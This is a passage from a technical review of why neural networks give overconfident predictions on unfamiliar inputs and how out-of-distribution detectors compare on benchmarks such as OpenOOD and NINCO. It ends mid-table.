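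Hein and colleagues also ran the test on networks they had trained to be unsure about noise. The median factor rose to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST, but did not change on CIFAR-100. A large enough factor always produced 99.9 percent confidence, as the theorem requires.

### Radial basis functions

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. Its logits are sums of bell curves centered on the training examples $x_l$:

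$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from every example, all the bell curves are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives an even split. Hein and colleagues proved how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

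$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the required distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, every class has a predicted probability between 9 and 11 percent.

This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' results on noise and shows that softmax alone does not force confidence upward. Because RBF networks generalize poorly, later researchers have mostly tried to give ReLU networks the same behavior far from the training data without losing accuracy.

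### Ensembles and dropout

Two popular ways to estimate uncertainty combine several predictions. An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks. Dropout switches off random units in one network and averages over repeated runs. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that neither method solves the problem for ReLU networks. If no entry of $V$ is zero in the region where the input ends up for each network, the uncertainty score approaches a fixed value as one input feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed. They proved this for four scores, including the maximum softmax probability and two measures of how much the networks disagree.

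Far from the training data, each network is normally certain of some class, so the ensemble's average confidence in a class is the share of networks that choose it. If four of five networks are certain of class A and one is certain of class B, the ensemble's confidence in A stays at 0.8 no matter how much further the input moves. If all five agree, as networks trained on the same data often do, it stays at 1.

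Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. That goes a little beyond the theorem, which proves that the score stops changing but not that it settles at a confident value. Networks that disagreed in every direction would still flag distant inputs. The paper's tests on a small two-dimensional dataset offer some support for this, since an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had less extensive areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one. The condition on $V$ also fails sometimes, for instance where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature being increased. For one test network, it failed at about 6 percent of the plotted points.

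### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values and averages the predictions over that range. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that for two-class networks this usually keeps confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data, even when only the last layer is Bayesian. They used the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained network without retraining it. With two classes, this does not change which class the network picks.

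In the earlier example, let the first logit be $w \max(0, x)$, where $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $s$. For positive $x$, a standard approximation gives the average confidence as

$$\sigma\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} s^2 x^2}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to $x$, so the fraction levels off at about $1.6/s$. This limits the confidence to 0.83 when $s = 1$, but when $s = 0.25$ the limit is 0.998, which is too high to be much of a safeguard. The confidence is again the result of a kind of vote, now among all the plausible weights, and it depends on how widely they vary.

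Kristiadi and colleagues proved their result only for two classes, but they also tested networks with more. They scaled noise images by a factor of 2,000 and measured the networks' average confidence.

| Trained on | Standard network | Bayesian last layer | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
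| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

They write that all the Bayesian methods did well far from the data. But the last-layer version failed on MNIST, where its AUROC was 0.096, meaning it was usually more confident on the scaled noise than on real digits. The other results may also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used unscaled uniform noise to choose the Gaussian's width.

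A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), explains why the ceiling can be so high. The variance of the network's output grows with the square of the distance, only just fast enough to keep pace with the growing logits. The paper's method adds a random function, in effect infinitely many extra ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance and is negligible near the data. In the example with $s = 1$, an added variance of $x^3$ lowers the confidence to 0.62 at $x = 10$ and 0.54 at $x = 100$. With this addition, the predicted probabilities approach an even split for any number of classes as the distance grows, and the average logits do not change.

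### Models of familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Another repair adds a separate estimate of whether the input is familiar. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density model to the training data, $p(x \mid \text{in})$, and another to a broad collection of other images, $p(x \mid \text{out})$. Treating both origins as equally likely, they combine the two with the classifier's own probability $q_k(x)$:

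$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)\, p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}.$$

Suppose a ten-class network is completely certain, so that $q_k = 1$. The final confidence is 0.99 if the input is 100 times as likely under the first model as under the second, and 0.11 if it is 100 times less likely. The top class stays the same because the formula only moves the probabilities toward an even split.

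Both density models are mixtures of Gaussian bell curves, and the guarantee requires all the curves in the second model to be wider than those in the first. Wide curves fall off more slowly, so far from the data the second model dominates and the confidence approaches $1/K$. Meinke and Hein give an explicit distance beyond which this holds to any chosen precision. They avoided more powerful generative models because nobody could control the likelihoods those models would assign to distant inputs. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) points out that Gaussian mixtures are too crude for complex images, so the method gives no guarantee for unfamiliar images close to the training data.

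Their own method, ProoD, replaces the density models with a second network that estimates the probability $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ that an input is familiar:

$$p_k(x) = q_k(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p_{\text{in}}(x)\bigr).$$

This second network is also a ReLU network, but all its last-layer weights are negative. Its hidden units are never below zero, so they can only lower the familiarity score. Along a ray on which any of them keeps growing, the score falls without limit and the predicted probabilities approach an even split across the classes. ProoD also gives a guarantee near particular unfamiliar images. If a calculation shows that $p_{\text{in}}$ is at most 0.2 for every slightly altered version of such an image, then a ten-class network's confidence is at most 0.28 on all of them. This calculation has to be done separately for each image. The classifier can have any design,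 and Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy.

Researchers can also fit density models to a network's internal features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to treatments, restates a theorem of this kind for an earlier design, NatPN. The theorem's proof uses the same ray argument as Hein and colleagues' theorem. Features that grow without limit along a ray end up where the density model assigns almost no probability, and the network can treat that as a lack of evidence. Vogelstein (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, instead replaces the affine formula in each polytope with a bell-shaped one that fades with distance.

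### Images, measurements and text

A valid image can't be far from the training data in the theorem's sense, because pixel values have a maximum. If the brightest pixel is at half that maximum, the image's pixel values can only be doubled. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. The theorem can't establish that static or a photograph of the wrong object will get high confidence. The experiments with noise and clipped inputs show that this happens, but only for the networks and kinds of input tested.

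Some other inputs have no such ceiling. In a hospital record, a misplaced decimal point can make one laboratory value a hundred times too large, which is close to the case Ulmer and Cinà studied. Time also has no ceiling. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that forecast a patient's condition from a brain scan and a future date. The theorem describes what happens as that date becomes infinitely distant, but the paper reports that predictions already reach their limiting behavior a few years past the available data.

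The theorem doesn't apply to text, because a language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and tokens can't be scaled along a ray. Ulmer and Cinà note that arguments about limits can't be used for categorical inputs. The theorem therefore can't explain why a model describes an X-ray that nobody attached.

### Smooth activations, normalization and transformers

Many modern networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so they are not exactly piecewise affine. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. At $x = 200$, one network gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but logits that grew in the same way would also push the largest softmax probability toward 1.

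Layer normalization makes a larger difference. It subtracts the mean from each number in a hidden layer and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all the numbers double, the mean and standard deviation double too, so the output stays the same. Far along a ray, the scaling factor therefore cancels out, and the logits settle at finite values instead of growing. Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, does not have this effect because it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training, which makes it another affine step.

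*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks that predict numbers, one layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the average output over random starting weights within a finite bound, at any distance from the training data. Without layer normalization, some training sets make that average grow without limit. In experiments with ordinary small networks, the standard network's output continued in a straight line beyond the data, while the outputs of those with layer normalization leveled off. The guarantee depends on how training picks the weights. The paper also proves that other weights that fit the training data equally well can produce outputs of any size despite the normalization.

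Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many normalization layers, but skip connections carry unnormalized numbers around them. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that the internal layers therefore do not limit the output by themselves. A normalization just before the output does, and standard transformers have one. It keeps the final vector of $d$ features within a length of

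$$\max_i |\gamma_i|\,\sqrt{d} + \lVert \beta \rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the layer's learned scale and offset. In transformers that Naim and colleagues trained to continue polynomials from examples, predictions leveled off at fixed values once the inputs left the training range. A transformer trained without the final normalization had no such limit, but its errors still grew sharply when the polynomials had larger coefficients than in training.

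Limiting the logits only weakly limits confidence. With 768 features, a scale of 1 and no offset, the normalized final vector can be up to 27.7 long. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by 27.7, and the confidence can come within a trillionth of 1. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and a final normalization, and Gupta and colleagues' searches still found static that it classified with a median confidence above 99 percent. Normalization removes the mechanism that forces confidence to 1 along a ray, but the network can still assign almost full confidence to a meaningless input.

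Confidence does not always rise as images become less like the training data. Rocha and colleagues cite measurements by Kang and colleagues in which the outputs of image networks drifted toward a constant close to the best prediction possible without the input.

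## Measurements: when confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers are usually less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, unless someone selected the images for high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this by comparing each network's confidence on its own test images with its confidence on noise and on images from other collections. The AUROC column shows how well MSP separates the two groups.

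| Trained on | Unfamiliar input | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |

Every AUROC is far above 0.5, the score for random guessing, yet the average confidence never drops below 56 percent. For the CIFAR-100 network, an even split would give each class 1 percent.

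The two photo classifiers were equally confident on noise, but the CIFAR-100 network's confidence separated noise from valid images less well, presumably because it was less confident on valid images than the other network. It misclassified 20.7 percent of its test images, and its average confidence on these errors was 66 percent, lower than its confidence on noise.

### The 95 percent threshold

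Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how much noise a fixed threshold would accept. It could accept a very large share even with an average of 77 percent and an AUROC of 0.88, as these invented scores show.

| Confidence | Valid images | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 87 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0 |

The average confidence is 0.92 on valid images and 0.77 on noise, and the AUROC is 0.88. To accept 95 of the 100 valid images, the threshold has to be 0.60 or lower, and at 0.60 it also accepts 90 of the 100 noise images. A threshold of 0.90 would reject all the noise, but also 13 valid images. The least confident valid images determine the threshold, so noise that scores higher than they do is also accepted.

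Real detectors accept a large share of unfamiliar photographs. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five collections of OOD images. At the 95 percent threshold, MSP accepted 52.7 percent of these images on average, ranging from 27.0 percent for the most accurate classifier to 72.0 percent for a ResNet-50. Stray images of ImageNet classes, which most of the collections contain in some number, do not explain the result, because the average was 58.9 percent on the one collection whose makers had removed them.

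### The best constant guess

Lower confidence on strange images may be part of a broader pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often drift toward one fixed answer as its inputs become less like the training data. That answer is close to the best one the network could give without looking at the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

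$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant guess is the proportion of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, this guess is 10 percent for each, the lowest confidence possible. But if 95 percent of the training X-rays are normal, a classifier that reverted completely to the constant guess would still be 95 percent confident in "normal".

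Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or different data. The changes included digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artworks of ImageNet objects, clip art in place of product photos, blurred faces, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and Amazon reviews by other customers. Depending on the dataset, the networks had one or more of three tasks, each with its own loss:

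- They predicted class probabilities, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- They predicted a number and a standard deviation, with a loss based on the Gaussian distribution.
- They predicted the reward for each possible answer, with squared error as the loss.

To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct source, where 0.5 means the two sets look the same and 1 means they are fully distinguishable. The researchers then measured how far the network's predictions were from the best constant guess. This distance tended to shrink as the OOD score rose, for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

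The number-predicting networks are important evidence because they gave larger standard deviations as the inputs became stranger, as the best constant guess requires. Smaller logits on strange images could explain why a classifier drifts toward an even split, but not why these standard deviations grew.

The evidence also has weak points. The scores and distances are averages over whole test sets, which can hide individual images that the network classified with high confidence. The researchers kept only the Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident on their errors even when the data is familiar, so this choice favors the hypothesis. The test inputs also still had correct labels, so those with heavy noise or blur come closest to inputs without evidence.

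### Features that shrink from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to what happens inside the network. With weights $W$, a bias $b$ that is the same for every input and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, a layer turns features $\phi(x)$ into

$$\sigma(W\phi(x) + b).$$

A trained weight matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, and the features of training images mostly point in the amplified directions. Suppose $W$ multiplies the first of two features by 3 and the second by 0.1. A familiar input with features (1, 0) becomes (3, 0). A strange input with features (0.1, 0.995) is equally long, but it becomes about (0.3, 0.1), which is roughly a tenth as long as (3, 0). If this happens in several layers, little of the input's signal remains, and the biases largely determine the output.

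In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the signal $W\phi(x)$ in the later layers weakened as the researchers rotated digits further or added more noise to photographs. The features also aligned less with the directions that the weights amplify. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant guess. They found similar trends in an ImageNet network shown sketches and artworks, and in networks with and without normalization layers.

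The biases may come to encode the constant guess because networks learn that guess first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, 2024) proves that deep networks without nonlinear functions learn in this order, and shows signs of the same early phase in convolutional networks. For ReLU networks, Kang and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting only a narrow set of features produces a large output. They hypothesized, but did not prove, that unfamiliar inputs fall outside that set.

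Networks do not always revert to the constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers altered MNIST digits to mislead the classifier, the features grew in every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. Such an attack may adjust the image until its features align better with the weights. A network that estimated ages from faces showed a similar effect without an attack. It reverted to the constant guess on blurred photographs, but when the photographs had impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its features grew and it predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

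Müller and Hein found that OOD images produce larger features than valid images in some widely used ImageNet models, so smaller features on OOD images are not a general rule either. Newer work on detectors is also divided. *DAVIS* (2026) still builds on the idea that OOD images produce weaker, more uniform activity. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that feature size mostly adds misleading confidence on CIFAR-10 but provides useful information on ImageNet.

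Black and single-color images often produce small features, according to Müller and Hein, but this can make them harder to detect. The Mahalanobis method, a popular detector, measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class. In many models, images with small features get small distances, so the detector accepts them as familiar. Müller and Hein tested the method with three models on 17 kinds of simple synthetic images. It accepted at least 10 percent of the images for 5, 10 or 14 of the kinds, depending on the model. When they first rescaled every image's features to the same overall size, it accepted less than 10 percent of every kind with all three models.

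### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that logit-based detectors work because strange images lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. A network trained on cats and dogs may have features for fur and snouts but none for wings. An airplane then gets low logits because it has no fur, and its wings don't affect them.

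Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and boats, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. To find the features that respond to the object, they blurred it but not the background and recorded which features changed. They then calculated how much each feature lowered the top logit on images of new objects. For the image with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 points of the drop, and all the other features they tracked accounted for 1.3. Across 857 images of new objects, the same kind of feature caused nearly all the variation in the top logit. On the new objects that the detector rated least novel, these features contributed more to the top logit than they did on average for known objects.

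The hypothesis also led to three predictions:

- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more features. With 80 extra classes, the AUROC for ten CIFAR-100 classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89.
- The largest logit should be a better score than the Mahalanobis distance, which does not select the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.60.

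The third result has not held up in general. In Müller and Hein's tests, the Mahalanobis method accepted an average of 42.5 percent of out-of-distribution images, and the largest-logit method accepted 49.0 percent. The other two results do not depend on that comparison.

If the hypothesis is right, an invalid input passes whenever it contains enough of what the network has learned to recognize. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a picture with a familiar object next to a new one, where the familiar object keeps the logit high and the new one goes undetected. The problem is worse when the wrong image comes from the same domain as the right one. Another patient's chest X-ray has the same ribs, lungs and heart shadow, so no familiar feature is missing and confidence should not fall. A detector's success on black frames or static is therefore no reason to expect it to catch the wrong X-ray.

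New categories can cause the same difficulty when they closely resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the network mistakes the new category for a familiar one with high confidence. A better score may not help, because the features can lack the necessary information. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both valid and OOD images, an advantage that real detectors do not have. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder OOD collections from ImageNet, although a nonlinear one might have done better.

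Selection also makes confidence scores unreliable on ordinary photographs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested how well various scores reveal an image classifier's errors. MSP had an AUROC of 0.85 on images with added noise and 0.83 on blurred ones, but only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong.

### Scaled inputs and bounded inputs

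These results are consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a single input whose values grow without limit. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images whose pixel values stayed within a fixed range, and their theory assumes that all inputs lie within a fixed distance of the origin.

A two-class ReLU network without biases shows how both results can be true. Multiplying its input by $\alpha$ multiplies both logits by $\alpha$. Suppose a familiar photograph produces a gap of 10 between the logits, which gives a confidence of 0.99995. A strange image that aligns poorly with the weights might produce a gap of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying the strange image by 20 raises its gap to 10 and its confidence to 0.99995. A large enough $\alpha$ can always offset the smaller gap caused by poor alignment. This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' scaling test, but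 a valid image can rarely be scaled that much before its pixels exceed the maximum value.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the type of output. They argue that a network that predicts numbers can produce ever larger ones, whereas softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1. This explanation is incomplete for classifiers, because a probability can still approach 1, and the limit on the inputs matters more. Rocha and colleagues also point out that a plausible constant raises less suspicion than a wildly wrong number. If a network returns the average age for every badly blurred face, its answer looks normal, and nothing in the output reveals the problem unless the network also predicts a standard deviation.

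### Guessing or abstaining

Reverting to a constant guess can be safe or unsafe, depending on the guess. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that gave 1 point for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points on average. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as its inputs became stranger, because abstaining had the best average reward. A standard classifier almost never abstained, since abstaining was never the correct label in its training. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network scored higher on strange ones.

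Language models can learn a similar fallback. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When the training examples included correct answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge, it gave wrong answers to other unfamiliar questions. When those examples were labelled "I don't know" instead, it increasingly gave that answer to other unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. These were complete questions about facts the model had not learned, so the experiment does not show how a model responds when an image is missing.

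Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal the problem either. In *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), GPT-4V and versions of Gemini and Claude from that period answered questions about images degraded by noise, blur or compression, and stated their confidence. Most of the scores were high, and they did not match the share of correct answers. The model generates a stated score as part of its text, so the score need not fall even if the image's features shrink inside the network.

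## Benchmarks: how detectors score on blank, distant and similar images

A detector can score an image using a trained network's confidence, its raw logits, or the features in its last hidden layer. Benchmarks compare these scores on fixed collections of invalid images. The rankings differ a great deal between black frames, photographs of unrelated things, and photographs of things that closely resemble a training class.

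### The main families of detector

Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be an image's logits and $h$ its vector of last-layer features. In every formula below, a higher score means a more familiar image.

MSP takes the largest softmax probability. The energy score uses the sum that softmax divides by:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 2.41, while logits of −8, −9 and −10 give −7.59. MSP is the same for both sets, so the energy score can be used to detect uniformly low logits when MSP cannot.

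The Mahalanobis method uses the features. It computes the average features $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how the features of training images vary around those averages. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k\, (h - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which training images hardly vary. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 0.04, being 2 units from the mean adds 1 to the distance in the first feature and 100 in the second. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the image's distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, which is meant to help with near-OOD images.

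Nearest-neighbor detectors do not assume that each class forms one cloud. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance to the $m$-th closest training image:

$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(m)} \rVert, \qquad \hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Cosine detectors use only the angle between an image's features and the nearest class average. With CLIP, the encoded text "A photo of a sea lion" can replace the average for that class, so the detector needs class names but no training images. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between the image and each class's text, then takes the largest result.

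ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. The features of training images lie mostly along a limited set of directions. ViM takes the part $r$ of an image's features that lies outside those directions and turns its length into an extra logit, $z_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert$, where $\alpha$ puts it on the same scale as the real ones. The score is the negative of the extra logit's softmax probability:

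$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = -\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

With real logits of 2, 1 and 0, an extra logit of 0 gets 8 percent of the probability and an extra logit of 4 gets 83 percent.

### Near and far images in OpenOOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under common rules. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the researchers sorted the invalid images by content. The near group contains other small photographs of objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so the researchers sorted the ImageNet test collections by how difficult they were for detectors. Part of the gap between near and far scores on ImageNet therefore comes from how the groups were chosen.

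The near group for ImageNet contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and the smaller NINCO. The far group contains plants, textures and a varied set of web photographs. The table gives AUROC for some methods. ASH, which was among the newest, discards most of an image's features before computing the score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
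|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

On ImageNet, replacing MSP with ASH closes about 70 percent of the gap to a perfect score on far images, but only 9 percent on near ones. ViM and nearest neighbors score higher than MSP on far images and lower on near ones. The highest near score in the study was 0.82, from ASH on a network trained on images that had been distorted and blended for variety. These scores are from 2023, and OpenOOD has a public leaderboard for newer methods.

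Far images are not always easier. MSP on a CIFAR-100 classifier scored 0.80 on the near group and 0.78 on the far group.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two large pretrained networks. CLIP, working only from class names, was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier at detecting far images but had no clear advantage on near ones. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did better than the ordinary classifier on both after the researchers trained a simple classifier on its features. They thought it was too early to judge CLIP because most detectors at the time did not work with it.

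Outlier exposure also trains the classifier on outside images, teaching it to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes for those images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the near score from MSP's 0.80 to 0.88, but the far score only from 0.78 to 0.81. Several methods that used no outside images did better on the far group. The outside images resembled one of the near collections, so the training helped mainly with similar images.

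A detector can also make false abstentions, rejecting valid images such as a blurred photograph of a dog. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs of ImageNet's own classes to the valid images, MSP's near score fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points.

In these benchmarks, a "near" image shows a new kind of object that looks like the known ones. A wrong image from the same domain shows no new kind of object, so a detector with a perfect near-OOD score could still miss it.

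### Training classes among the invalid images

A benchmark score is meaningful only if the images labelled invalid really are invalid. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) looked for objects from the 1,000 training classes in 400 random images from each of the common test collections for ImageNet.

| Collection | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
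| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the categories themselves overlap. Places has one for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases, a Places photograph happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

These errors penalize good classifiers. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognized a roadside pole, an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. An older ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence, and got credit for rejecting the image. After the researchers removed such images from their Species sample, the share of images that the transformer wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and 33.2 with the Mahalanobis method, which changed the gap between the two detectors.

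Mislabeling also accounts for part of the apparent difficulty of OpenOOD's near group. If 41.6 percent of SSB-hard images show a training class, and a perfect detector scores them like any other valid images, it ranks them correctly in only half of the comparisons that involve them. Its AUROC would be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this. It has 5,879 images in 64 categories, including animals, plants, foods and household objects. They chose the categories to be varied and difficult and checked every image themselves. They report FPR95 for each category and then average over categories, which gives small categories the same weight as large ones.

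The best detector Bitterwolf and colleagues tested applied the Mahalanobis method to a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with 21,843 classes. It wrongly accepted 27.5 percent of images on average, compared with 51.9 percent for MSP on the same network. Without this pretraining, a ViT of the same design wrongly accepted 60.0 percent with the Mahalanobis method. They checked whether pretraining helped mainly with NINCO categories that also appear in ImageNet-21K, and found no substantial difference.

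On natural images, the best method for all but one of the classifiers used the network's features directly. But no method worked well on every network. On a ResNet-50, the feature-based Mahalanobis method wrongly accepted 85.9 percent of NINCO images, while MSP accepted 72.4 percent.

Results also varied widely around the 27.5 percent average. The best detector accepted none of the California pitcher plants, but it accepted 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with ImageNet's sea lions. It accepted 91 percent of the cat-faced spiders, which resemble barn spiders. It also failed on some things that people easily tell apart, accepting 84 percent of the donuts, which the network took for bagels.

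The photographs contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions more accurately. A ViT that classifies images into the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, recognized 92 percent of the same fur seals and classified only 6 percent of them as sea lions. The ViT in the best detector was also first trained on ImageNet-21K, but its later training on 1,000 classes did not require it to distinguish the two animals.

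### Black frames and other simple images

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as black, white and grey frames, single colors, stripes and several kinds of noise. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10 percent of them at the usual threshold. The researchers count failures rather than averaging the results because a camera fault can produce a black frame, and good scores on noise would not make up for accepting it. The table shows the share of images accepted in four of the tests.

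| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext, ImageNet only | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only | Cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ViT, pretrained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ViT, pretrained | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0% |
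| ViT, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ConvNext, a modern convolutional network, accepted every black, white and grey frame when used with ViM or the Mahalanobis method. Plain confidence, measured by maximum softmax probability (MSP), rejected them all but accepted most of the striped images. Passing one simple test also doesn't guarantee passing a similar one, since some detectors rejected most single-color images but accepted every black one.

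ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while the two cosine-based scores did so on only 7. Mahalanobis's failures fit Müller and Hein's later finding that blank images often produce small features.

A detector's results on simple images say little about its results on similar ones, as these combinations show.

| Detector | Simple tests failed, of 17 | NINCO images accepted |
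|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 0 | 27.5% |
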